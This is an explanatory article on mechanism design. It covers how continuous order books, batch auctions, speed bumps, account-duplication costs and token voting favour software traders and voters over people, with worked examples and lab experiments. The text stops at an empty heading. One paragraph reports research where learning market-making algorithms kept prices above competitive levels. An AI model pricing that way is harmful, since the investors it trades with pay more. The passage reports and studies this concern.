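# Which markets, auctions and voting systems favour machine participants over human ones

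## What it means for a set of rules to favour machines

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the actions of many participants into a price, an allocation or a decision. A stock exchange turns offers to buy and sell into a share price, an auction turns bids into a winner and a payment, and an election turns ballots into a result. People once took nearly all of those actions, but programs now take many of them, and some sets of rules suit programs better than other sets do.

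*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) quotes an early description by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, in which each participant faces "a console with one or more dials to set" and the settings of all the dials together determine who receives what. Hurwicz was describing economic life in general, but Li explains that economists who design real marketplaces take the rules literally. The rules of a sealed-bid auction, for example, specify which bids the seller permits and how the bids determine the winner and the payments. In this literal sense, a mechanism includes details that seem merely technical, such as how often an exchange matches orders, how long a vote stays open and what a newcomer must show to open an account. Many of the advantages that programs hold over people come from such details.

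A machine participant is software that trades, bids, votes or donates without a person approving each action. It can be a ten-line script or an agent that runs on a language model. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of mechanism theory, lists three kinds that already conduct business: autobidders, which place advertising bids to meet a budget or target; pricing algorithms; and language-model agents.

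Such software may do well because it judges better than people do, or because the rules favour it. A structural advantage is a gain that the rules give to machines even when their judgement is no better than a person's. We can find one by holding judgement equal, changing the rule, and seeing whether the machines' share of the money or the power changes. Suppose that a person and a program, given a minute each, would put exactly the same value on a concert ticket. If the seller offers the ticket at a fixed price to whoever answers first, the program will get it every time because it answers faster. If the seller collects requests for an hour and then draws lots, each will get it half the time. The difference is structural because the rule changed and nobody's judgement did.

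*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same comparison for research on trading agents. The mechanism would vary while the agents' capability and access to evidence stayed comparable. The population would also vary between people only, programs only, and a mixture, because a rule could be harmless among programs and still cost people money when they trade with programs.

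"Judgement" here means judgement about the matter being decided, such as what a share is worth or which proposal would serve a group better. A program that reads an announcement in a millisecond and draws the conclusion a person would draw in a minute has an advantage in speed rather than judgement. Skill at guessing what rivals will bid does not count as judgement either, because a change of rules can make it useless. This distinction is not always sharp, and nobody can hold judgement exactly equal outside an experiment. The nearest substitutes for an experiment are a rule change in a running market, where most participants stay the same, and a strategy so simple that it requires hardly any judgement. The rule change is an imperfect substitute because some traders leave and others rewrite their programs.

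### The vocabulary of trading and blockchains

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Traders can place a limit order, which waits in the book at a price they choose, or a market order, which trades at the best price available. The trader whose limit order is waiting is the maker, or liquidity provider, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. If the best offer to buy is 60 cents and the best offer to sell is 62, a taker who wants to buy immediately pays 62. A maker who buys at 60 and sells at 62 earns two cents. The maker's risk is that news arrives and a taker accepts the old price before the maker can withdraw it.

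On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they have a reason to buy it at any lower price. Observers therefore read a price of 62 cents as a probability of roughly 62%.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so no single company keeps it. A wallet is an account on that record, and whoever holds its secret key controls it. A token is a unit that a wallet can hold. Some tokens serve as money, and others give their holders votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members control its money and rules by voting on a blockchain.

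### Speed and attention

The speed demand of a mechanism is how much a participant loses by acting later than others. Suppose a contract on an event is offered at 62 cents when an announcement makes the event so likely that the contract is worth 95. The first trader to accept the offer gains 33 cents. The second finds it gone, even if they understood the announcement just as well. Traders call this latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price before whoever posted it can change it. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on AI agents as market participants, estimates that humans take minutes to days to make decisions while software responds in milliseconds, so software will almost always arrive first. But a mechanism with fast participants can still have a low speed demand. If sealed bids are due on Friday, for example, a bid submitted on Monday is treated the same as one submitted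 on Thursday. Exchanges can similarly reduce the speed demand with a batch auction, which matches all the orders from an interval at once and at a single price.

The attention demand is how many decisions, over how many hours, a participant must follow to take full part. Programs need no sleep and can follow many markets at once. They are also cheap to run, which may matter more. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for handing a task to an agent. One, unrelated to skill, is that the agent's time costs less than that of the person it acts for. When time costs less, a smaller gain is enough to make a task worth doing.

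A market can favour machines by dividing the same value into many small decisions. Suppose that considering one decision costs a person $5 of time and a program $0.01 of computing, and that both decide equally well. If the market offers 1,000 decisions worth $1 each, the person would lose $4 on each and so has no reason to take part, while the program gains 99 cents on each, or $990 in all. If the operator instead bundles the same $1,000 into ten decisions worth $100 each, the person can gain $95 on each, or $950 in all.

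If a total value *V* is split equally among *n* decisions, and each costs *c* to consider, a participant working alone gains *V* − *nc* when each decision is worth more than *c*, and otherwise stays out. With $1,000 at stake, the gain falls to zero at 200 decisions for the person, at $5 per decision, and at 100,000 for the program, at $0.01 per decision. Between those two numbers, only programs have a reason to take part.

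| Number of decisions | Value of each | Most a person can gain | Most a program can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $950 | $999.90 |
| 100 | $10 | $500 | $999 |
| 200 | $5 | $0 | $998 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $0 | $990 |

The arithmetic assumes that a large decision takes no longer to consider than a small one, which will often be false. If a $100 decision needs a hundred times the thought, it costs the person $500 and bundling achieves nothing. Bundling helps when most of the person's time goes on noticing the question, reading its terms and placing the order. Bundling also loses detail, because a market on ten broad questions doesn't answer a thousand narrow ones.

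The program's $990 also need not come at anyone's expense. If a sponsor pays for answers that no person would have given, the program has added something. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, sees this kind of benefit in prediction markets, where AIs could usefully bet on events that pay too little for a human to take part, as Fernau reports in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains*. If the $990 comes from slower traders on the other side of each bet, the same advantage transfers money from them to the program.

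### Strategy and duplicate accounts

The complexity demand is how much a participant needs to calculate about other participants' behaviour to act well. For example, a bidder might value a painting at $40 in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the winning bid. Bidding $40 gains nothing, so the bidder should bid less, but how much less depends on the rivals. A bid of $25 gains $15 if every rival bids less, but loses the painting if one bids $26. A program with a good model of past bids will forecast the rivals' bids better than most people can.

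The forecast has no value in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $40 can do no better than to bid $40, whatever the others do. Li compares this with a bid of $50. If the highest rival bid is $30, both bids win the painting for $30. If the highest rival bid is $45, only the $50 bid wins, and the bidder pays $5 more than the painting is worth to them. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when reporting one's true preferences is always a best choice.

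Even when rules are strategy-proof, a bidder who fails to see this may still bid badly. Li names three kinds of reasoning that can get in the way: thinking case by case about moves one cannot observe, planning one's own later moves, and working out what other participants believe. An ascending auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, removes the need for case-by-case thinking. At $30, below the item's value to the bidder, staying in can end no worse than leaving, and at $41, above that value, the bidder leaves. Li calls such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof because, at the point where honest play and a deviation first differ, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Li also treats the mental effort of taking part as a burden as real as any other, and argues that simple rules can reduce the advantage of more sophisticated participants.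 But a live ascending auction keeps the bidder watching while the price climbs, which is a problem for anyone with little time, so it can lower the complexity demand while raising the attention demand.

A fourth property is how easily one party can appear as many. Duplicate accounts, or Sybil accounts, are accounts that one party runs but the mechanism counts as different people. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an identity, which is whatever a system treats as a distinct participant, from the entity that controls it. A system may be unable to detect how many entities control its identities. This is normal on a blockchain. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of DAO voting rules, describes how one holder can split tokens over many wallets.

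Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, describe the property with a single number, the cost *c* of creating an identity. They point out that standard theory tacitly assumes this cost is infinite, while most work on false names assumes it is zero. The interesting cases lie between these. In their example, a mechanism divides a $10 reward in proportion to the number of accounts, other participants hold three accounts, and an account costs $0.10. A participant with one account earns a quarter of the reward minus the account's cost, or $2.40, and one with two accounts earns $3.80. If we extend the calculation, the best number is fourteen, which earns about $6.84 and leaves each of the other three accounts with 59 cents instead of $2.50. The second account adds $1.50 before costs and each later one adds less, so extra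 accounts would be unprofitable if each cost more than $1.50.

People can open duplicate accounts too, but with software, running fourteen takes little more effort than running one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, notes that an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no extra cost. The obvious defence is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to one distinct human being. It can keep agents out, but *Toward Web 4.0* points out that it cannot be used to count the agents a mechanism lets in, because an agent has no body to prove it is unique.

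Charging for each account can also favour a party with many accounts over a person with one. Maleki and colleagues analyse requirements that a party can meet once for several identities. Suppose a website asks for a phone number, a number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and each account takes a further 5 cents of work. A person with one account pays $1.05, while a party with five pays $1.25, or 25 cents an account. If the price of a number doubles, the person pays a dollar more and the other party only 20 cents more per account. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number avoids this, but also restricts people with an honest need for several.

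How much influence a participant can gain from duplicate accounts depends on what the rule counts. Extra accounts can add influence when each account gets one vote, or under quadratic funding, a matching rule that rewards projects more for having many donors than for large donations. They add none when each token gets one vote.

### Capital and owners

Rules that count holdings give the wealthy more influence than the poor, whether they act by hand or through software. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a design for decentralised voting, observes that influence over the Bitcoin record depends on computing effort and influence over Ethereum's depends on staked capital, meaning tokens locked up as security. Neither depends on the number of accounts. Capital also multiplies other advantages, such as speed. A fast taker with 62 cents gains 33 cents from the stale offer described above, and one with $62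 gains $33 if the offer is large enough. A fair test of structural advantage must therefore compare humans and machines with equal capital as well as equal judgement.

Most programs act for what economists call a principal, the person or firm that deploys the agent and keeps the proceeds. The $990 in the example goes to the program's owner, so a gain by machines is often a gain by people who have good software over people who do not. A person who could rent the program for $100 would keep $890 and spend almost no time.

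It is uncertain whether such access will spread. Shahidi and colleagues expect the near-zero cost of copying software to hold prices down, but they also say that an agent's price could rise with the stakes if it performs better with more computing power. Low prices would narrow the gap between owners and everyone else. If prices rose with the stakes instead, structural advantage would look much like the advantage of capital.

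### Money and decision power

A participant can gain money in a market or power over a collective decision, and the two should be considered separately. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) similarly divides a mechanism's rules into a decision rule, which restricts the outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments, rewards and penalties. A trader can profit from contracts on an election without changing any votes, while a delegate, a person or program that votes with power lent by other token holders, can direct a treasury of millions and earn nothing. Money can also bring power. In a decision market, an organisation adopts whichever option the prices favour, so traders can influence the decision by moving the prices. Trading profits can also buy voting tokens.

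Profit after costs measures financial gain well enough. Power is harder to measure because it depends on how often the participant could have changed the outcome by acting differently. A participant's share of the votes is only a rough guide to this, because under majority rule someone with 51 of 100 votes decides every outcome and the other 49 votes have no effect.

Low attention costs give machines power as well as money. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) describes a problem for blockchain organisations, where studying proposals and voting are costly but one holder may have little chance of changing the result. To continue the earlier example, suppose a person would gain $1,000 if the better proposal passed and had a one in a thousand chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting would be worth $1 to that person but take $5 of time, so the person would abstain. A program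 with the same stake and opinion would vote, because voting would cost it only a cent. If most people reason this way, programs will cast most of the ballots even though they hold a small share of the voting rights. The effect is limited because each vote carries more weight as fewer people vote, and at some point voting becomes worth $5 of a person's time again.

Delegation is the usual remedy. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (2025) describes a system in which informed people vote directly and others pass their votes to representatives they trust, so they don't have to follow every issue. If the representative is a program, the person's vote still counts, but the program determines how it is cast. The person must then study the proposals to learn whether the program voted well, whereas someone who hands money to a trading program can at least see the result in an account balance.

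## Stock exchanges and trading speed

During the trading day, most stock exchanges run a continuous order book. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader whose message arrives a millionth of a second before a rival's goes first. This rule rewards quick reactions to public news, even when the news takes no skill to interpret, which makes speed on an exchange a fairly pure case of structural advantage.

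### Why a continuous order book rewards speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains the reward for speed with a simple model of one share, whose value everybody can observe at every moment. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 index is a close real example, because traders can read its value from the price of index futures in Chicago. Ordinary investors arrive at random to buy or sell for reasons of their own, such as saving for retirement. Several high-frequency trading firms, whose programs send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, can post quotes for these investors or wait for another firm's quote to go out of date. All the firms are equally fast and equally well informed.

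Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and one of five such firms, the market maker, offers to buy one share at $9.99 and to sell one at $10.01. Public news then raises the value to $10.05, which makes the offer to sell four cents too cheap. The maker sends a message to cancel it, and at the same moment the other four firms send orders to buy at $10.01. Each firm has a one in five chance of being first, so the maker loses four cents in four cases out of five, or 3.2 cents on average, and each of the other firms gains 0.8 cents on average. The maker usually loses even though it understands the news as soon as its rivals do, because its one message is competing against four.

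Traders call taking a stale quote "sniping", and a firm will post quotes only if this pays as well as sniping does. The maker must therefore collect four cents from ordinary investors for each such piece of news: 3.2 cents to cover its losses and 0.8 cents to match what it could have earned by sniping. An investor who buys at $10.01 or sells at $9.99 loses one cent relative to the share's true value, so four investors must trade for every piece of news. If only two do, the maker has to quote about 1.7 cents either side of the true value instead of one.

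Suppose news moves the value by *J*, the maker quotes a distance *h* either side of the value, and *k* investors trade between one piece of news and the next. The quotes then settle where *kh* = *J* − *h*. The left side is the total investors pay between pieces of news, and the right side is the profit from winning one race.

Competition does not remove the prize, because the number of firms does not appear in this equation. With ten firms instead of five, the maker loses nine races in ten and each sniper wins less often, but the prize is still four cents and investors still pay for it. Faster equipment doesn't remove it either. A firm that buys a quicker connection wins every race until its rivals buy one too, and then they are all equally fast again but have less money. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading rules, describes this as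 a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm has to invest in speed although all would be better off if none did. In the long run, firms keep entering the race until spending on speed uses up the prize.

Spending on trading speed can be very large. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a $300 million private cable between Chicago and New York, which opened in 2010 and cut the round trip for a message from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues looked for the effect of such investment in the prices of Chicago index futures and the matching New York fund. When the two prices moved out of line, the typical opportunity to profit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, but the profit from each opportunity barely changed.

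The public seems to get little in return for this. Chen and colleagues cite an old argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that trading early on information that will soon come out anyway earns a private profit but has little social value. Hardly anybody will make a better investment decision because a price became correct a few milliseconds sooner.

### How common the races are and what they cost

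Races between traders are hard to find in ordinary market data because the data include successful orders but not failed ones. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that an observer who sees only the winner cannot be sure that a race took place. In these data, a lone buyer of a share looks the same as a firm that beat five others to it.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message records from 2015, which include the failed attempts that ordinary order book data omit. A sniper who comes too late leaves an order that could not be filled, and a maker who comes too late leaves a request to cancel an offer that somebody had already accepted. A race appears as a burst of messages from several firms about the same quote, some of which succeed and some of which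 fail.

Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. The average prize was only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the race wins and more than 80% of the losses, so the loser of a race is usually another fast firm. Slower investors pay indirectly, as in the model, because market makers post wider quotes to cover their losses.

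Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at roughly half a basis point of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. A person who makes one such trade a month would pay about $6 a year, and a fund that trades $1 billion a year would pay about $50,000. They put the total across the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. They also calculate that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. The London figures are stronger evidence than the global one because they come from a direct count. The global figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

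These data are now more than ten years old. Newer studies show that exchanges still operate on the same timescale, but these studies mostly use public data and so cannot repeat the count. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) measures the gaps between successive events on an exchange and finds that they cluster around 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). The paper divides each gap into the time a trader's system takes to decide and the time messages spend travelling and passing through the exchange's computer. The fastest systems decide within a few microseconds, so nearly all of the 29 is travel and processing. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, about 7,000 times as long as the 29-microsecond gap.

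*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports similar clusters of orders at CME, the large Chicago futures exchange. The paper treats races as the leading explanation but notes that confirming it would require data like that used by Aquilina and colleagues, which showed when every participant's order entered the system. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts opportunities instead of races. If the best offer to sell is $10.01 and the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell then jumps above $10.02, somebody could have bought at a stale price. Such a count can cover many shares and years, but it cannot show who raced or who won.

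Fast traders can also profit because they receive prices sooner. In the United States, they can buy a direct feed from each exchange, while others rely on a feed that combines them all. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites measurements from 2015 and 2016 in which direct feeds took tens of microseconds and the combined feed took about 1,128. The combined feed has since become faster. The same paper cites a study of dark pools, private venues that hide waiting orders and often copy their prices from a public exchange. When a dark pool traded at a copied price that was out of date, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side between 96% and 99% of the time, compared with about half if luck had decided the trades. These percentages don't measure how much money changed hands.

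### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, instead of handling orders one at a time. An order that arrived at the start of an interval would have no priority over one that arrived at the end.

Speed would then matter only when news came just before a batch closed. Suppose one trader reacts to news 0.1 milliseconds later than another and the exchange runs a batch every 100 milliseconds. If the news arrives early in the interval, both get their orders in. The faster trader has an advantage only if the deadline falls within the 0.1 milliseconds between the two orders, which happens for one piece of news in a thousand. In general, a speed gap of *δ* matters for a fraction *δ*/*τ* of news when the interval is *τ*, or for all news if the gap is longer than the interval.

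| Speed gap | Batch every 0.1 seconds | Batch every second | Batch every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1% | 0.01% | less than 0.001% |
| 10 milliseconds | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Batches also reduce the maker's losses in the few cases where speed still matters. Suppose the news reaches the four snipers from the earlier example just in time, and the maker is too slow to withdraw the offer at $10.01. In a continuous book, the first sniper to arrive would pay $10.01. In a batch, a sniper can beat the others only by bidding more, not with a faster cable, so the four push the price up towards $10.05, and the maker receives that price.

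The table shows that a batch of a tenth of a second removes nearly all of the advantage that one trading firm has over another. Market makers lose less to snipers, so they can quote closer to the true value, and ordinary investors pay less. But a person who is two seconds behind still cannot compete on reaction time, because the batches in which the fast firms respond to the news have already closed.

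With batches a minute apart, a person could compete on news that takes two seconds to absorb, but most news takes longer. Someone who needs 30 seconds to read an announcement would be too late half the time, and the exchange would have to run its batches about an hour apart to bring that below 1%. Long intervals also have drawbacks. An investor who needs to sell now has to wait without knowing the price, and a firm that has just bought shares cannot quickly sell something else to limit its risk. If other exchanges kept trading continuously, anyone in a hurry would go there instead.

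Short batches have few of these drawbacks, and their supporters expect further benefits. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would increase market depth, the amount that people can trade without moving the price much, and so make sudden brief crashes less likely. In their model, a maker who offers 2,000 shares instead of 1,000 loses twice as much to a sniper, but ordinary investors seldom want the second thousand, so offering them in a continuous market is hardly worthwhile. They also pointed out that continuous trading rests on the false assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast.

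### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have kept the continuous book and added a short delay, known as a speed bump. The delay only works if something is exempt from it, because messages that are all delayed by the same amount still arrive in the same order.

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. It exempts its own computer, which receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. Many orders at IEX are pegged, meaning the exchange automatically moves their price to follow the best price elsewhere. When that price changes, IEX can update the pegged orders before a sniper's order comes out of the coil. The delay doesn't protect ordinary limit orders in this way, because their owners' requests to cancel also pass through the coil. In 2020 IEX therefore added a kind of limit order that it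 reprices automatically whenever a formula predicts that the market is about to move.

Other exchanges exempt makers from the delay. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that take an existing offer, but exempted orders that could only add new offers, which gave makers time to cancel. The objection to this design is that makers can withdraw offers from anyone, including an ordinary investor who accepted a displayed price in good faith. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a similar four-millisecond delay proposed by the exchange operator Cboe, because Cboe had not shown that the rule would treat traders fairly.

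The delays at IEX and Alpha are far too short for a person to react in, but they can still help someone who isn't watching the market. A person who leaves a pegged order at IEX has the same 350 microseconds of protection as a trading firm, because the exchange reprices the order automatically. The prediction markets Polymarket and Crypto.com have also used delays.

### The move to auctions

No major stock exchange has replaced its continuous book with batches, but in Europe a growing share of trading takes place in auctions alongside the book. ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), a consultation by the EU's securities regulator, shows that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions grew from 3.2% to 7.9% of turnover. Closing auctions also grew, as did trading with systematic internalisers,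 which are firms that trade with clients directly from their own holdings.

The trend continued in 2026. According to the broker Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape Q2* (2026), public continuous trading made up 42.1% of the volume generally open to investors in the second quarter, almost five percentage points less than a year earlier. Closing auctions made up 24.3%.

The batch auctions in these figures differ from those Budish and colleagues proposed in that they usually start when suitable orders arrive and take their range of acceptable prices from a continuous market that is still running. This dependence may limit them. Besson, Falck and Morin (2026), in *Where to best source Passive Liquidity*, found that the share of liquidity in periodic auctions fell from 19% to 13% when prices were trending. Their employer, the exchange group Euronext, has an interest in the result because it runs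 continuous markets that compete with such auctions. Still, the finding is plausible, since an investor who expects the price to move against them has a reason to trade at once.

A closing auction reduces a slow trader's disadvantage much more. At the end of the trading day, the exchange collects orders for several minutes and matches them at one price, which becomes the official closing price. If the collection lasts five minutes, a trader who is two seconds behind is at a disadvantage for only 0.7% of the news that arrives in that time. The auction also requires little attention, because an investor can submit an order in the morning and do nothing more. Large traders may still act strategically by holding back their orders until the last moment to avoid revealing what they want.

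The clearest sign that investors prefer the closing auction comes from Amsterdam. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Markets*, a 2026 discussion paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), Cartea, Colliard and colleagues studied non-proprietary trading there, meaning trades that a firm carries out for clients and not with its own money. As Chen and colleagues report the result, 65% of this trading in large companies' shares on Euronext Amsterdam went through the continuous book in 2020, and less than 45% did in 2025. Much of it had moved to the closing auction. These percentages don't measure clients' share of all trading in the continuous book, which also depends on how much the trading firms traded for themselves.

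Chen and colleagues take the change as a sign that investors are moving their orders away from a market that rewards speed. This may be part of the explanation, but the growth of index funds may be another. These funds have grown a great deal, and they promise to match an index whose value depends on closing prices, so they have a strong reason to trade at the close even if no trader is faster than another. The Amsterdam figures cannot separate the two causes. The shift could also reinforce itself. If patient investors leave the continuous book, makers there meet a larger proportion of snipers, and in the model a smaller *k* leads to a wider *h*.

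### Whether fast traders help slow ones

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it has made trading cheaper for everyone, and they have good evidence that automation did so. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best quotes automatically, introducing the change at different times for different shares. This came close to an experiment, because the researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. Algorithmic trading increased after the switch and spreads narrowed, especially for large companies.

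A program can monitor thousands of shares and update every quote when the market moves, so its owner takes less risk than a human market maker and can accept a smaller margin. By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. Human market makers lost that business, but ordinary buyers of shares got better prices.

This evidence is compatible with the findings from London. Hendershott and colleagues compared more automation with less under a continuous order book, while Aquilina and colleagues took automation as given and asked how much the race to be first adds to investors' costs. Automated quoting can therefore have made trading cheaper even though the race cancels part of the saving. The case for batch auctions depends on whether exchanges can keep the benefit of automated quoting while removing the cost of the race. The model suggests they can, since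 programs would still quote in a batch auction and would be less exposed to snipers. No major exchange has switched from continuous trading to batches, so the 17% saving remains an estimate.

The evidence from 2003 may also be a poor guide to programs that learn their own strategies. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* describes research in which learning algorithms acting as market makers set prices well above the competitive level, even after long training. Reducing the tick size, which is supposed to make it easier to undercut a rival, sometimes made prices even less competitive. If real market makers behaved this way, investors could lose some of the gains from automation, and batch auctions alone would not solve the problem because its cause is weak price competition.

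### What is left for people to do

Programs already carry out most trading. The ECB, citing *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* by Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, puts algorithmic trading at 60–70% of share volume in the United States and other major markets. But much of this volume comes from decisions that people made earlier. A saver chooses a pension fund, the fund's manager decides to buy shares in a company, and a broker's program splits the order into small pieces and sends them to several exchanges over the day. The saver and the manager both take part in the market without reacting to anything within a second.

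The speed of the exchange affects these people mainly through cost, which is small at 50 cents per $10,000. The quality of the broker's program may matter more. A large fund can compare brokers and check the prices it received, but a person with a phone app has little way to do so. In the United States, an app's orders often go to a wholesale trading firm and never reach an exchange. The wholesaler still bases its price on the best public quote, so a race that widens this quote also makes the person's trade more expensive.

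Speed excludes human traders from only two activities: making markets and trading on public news in the first moments after it appears. A few firms with fast equipment now dominate both. These firms make money but gain little say over the companies whose shares they trade, because they seldom hold the shares long enough to vote at a shareholders' meeting.

Some economists and regulators are concerned about people's longer-term judgement of what to buy, as well as speed. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents may learn how people think and respond while people cannot understand or predict the agents, which would make prices harder for people to interpret. Brunnermeier's recommendations include separate markets that preserve a human fallback. In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch financial regulator AFM asks more cautiously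 whether the present infrastructure still suits markets with increasingly autonomous models.

A separate market for people would be a much bigger change than batching, because it would have to keep programs out, whereas a batch auction is open to everyone and makes speed less useful. It would also have fewer traders, which usually means wider spreads, and it would have to either exclude the automated market makers that made trading cheap or admit them under special rules. People could also still use a program to choose their trades and type in the orders themselves.

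## Experiments that put people and programs in the same market

Stock exchange records show who traded and at what price, but not what a share was worth to each trader, so it is hard to tell how much anyone gained. An experimenter can solve this by assigning those values. In a design the economist Vernon Smith introduced in 1962, the experimenter privately tells each buyer the most they may pay for a unit of an imaginary good, and each seller the least they may accept. Buyers and sellers then trade freely, and the experimenter rewards each of them according to the difference between their limit and the price they trade at.

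Suppose a buyer's limit is 250 and a seller's is 150. If they trade at 200, each gains 50. If they trade at 210, the seller gains 60 and the buyer 40, but the total is still 100. The experimenter knows every limit, so can work out the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. A trader's efficiency is their actual profit as a percentage of what they would earn if every trade happened at that price. If the equilibrium price is 200, the seller who got 210 has an efficiency of 120% and the buyer 80%. One group can score above 100% at another's expense, but the whole market cannot. The market scores below 100% when worthwhile trades don't happen.

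In these experiments, the experimenter tells participants what the good is worth, so they don't have to judge its value themselves. If programs still earn more than people, the reason must be speed, attention or skill at setting prices. A laboratory market can therefore show whether one of these matters, and in which direction. It cannot reliably show how much they matter on a real exchange, because the experimenter decides the number of traders, their limits and when their orders arrive. Participants also cannot move to another market or rent a program of their own. A session of ten or twenty minutes hardly tests attention, since nobody has to follow hundreds of contracts overnight.

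### The IBM experiment

Economists use the term "continuous double auction" for the kind of continuous trading that most stock exchanges run. Researchers had run many of these auctions with only people or only programs before Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM became the first to put both in the same one, in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001). Each mixed session had six people and six programs, and every participant was either a buyer or a seller throughout, according to Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), who later ran a related experiment.

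The IBM team used two bidding programs. The simpler one, ZIP, raises or lowers its profit margin in response to other traders' offers and trades. A ZIP seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks for $2.20. The other, MGD, uses recent trading to estimate the chance that somebody will accept each possible price, and picks the price with the highest expected gain. For a buyer with a limit of 250, a bid of 200 with a 90% chance of success gains 45 on average, while a bid of 180 with a 50% chance gains 35.

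Both programs could have traded far faster than any person, so the team made them sleep between actions. In five sessions, the programs woke about once a second and whenever anyone made an offer or traded. In the sixth, they woke every five seconds or after a trade.

The programs did better than the people in all six sessions. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the British government, gives their average efficiency as 102.6%, against 87.6% for the people. Das and colleagues had not expected this, because in earlier experiments people trading only with people and programs trading only with programs had both come close to 100%. Prices also stayed far from equilibrium, though they had reliably settled near it in the earlier experiments.

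The people fell 12.4 points short of 100%, while the programs finished 2.6 points above it. If the two groups could have earned similar amounts, only about a fifth of the people's shortfall went to the programs, and the rest was lost because worthwhile trades did not take place.

The session with slower programs suggests that they did not need to react within a second to win. But one session is weak evidence, and five seconds may still be less time than a person needs to read the screen, choose a price and type it in.

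### Slower programs and gradual orders

Foresight's reviewers found no replication of the IBM result in the decade after it. De Luca and Cliff then repeated the experiment at the University of Bristol, and the programs won again. Their paper *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011) reports that a newer program, Adaptive Aggressive (AA), did better against people than the earlier ones had.

All these experiments gave traders new orders at the start of each short trading period. In new sessions with students and finance professionals, Foresight released orders gradually over 20 minutes, much as investors arrive at a real exchange throughout the day. The programs were no longer clearly better than the people. In *Too Fast Too Furious* (2012), Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, a group that includes the same researchers, later wrote that the people had outperformed the programs, so changing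 the timing of orders was apparently enough to reverse the earlier result.

Cartlidge and colleagues then tested speed directly in seven sessions with 42 students and gradual orders. The AA programs acted every ten seconds in four sessions and every tenth of a second in the other three.

| Programs act every | Efficiency of programs | Efficiency of people | Efficiency of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
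| 10 seconds | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 96.6% | 90.6% | 93.6% |

Faster programs did better than the people, but almost entirely because the people did worse. The programs' own gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This differs from sniping on a stock exchange, where the faster trader takes money directly from the slower one. Cartlidge and colleagues suggest that people could take the slow programs' offers into account when planning their own, but were confused by the fast programs' offers or didn't notice them. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, fast programs make a market demand more attention even from people who are not trying to race them.

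*Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) found that when programs acted faster than people can, both groups traded more among themselves. This could explain some of the lost efficiency, because the best partner for a human seller is sometimes a program that has already bought from another program.

### Patience and several orders at once

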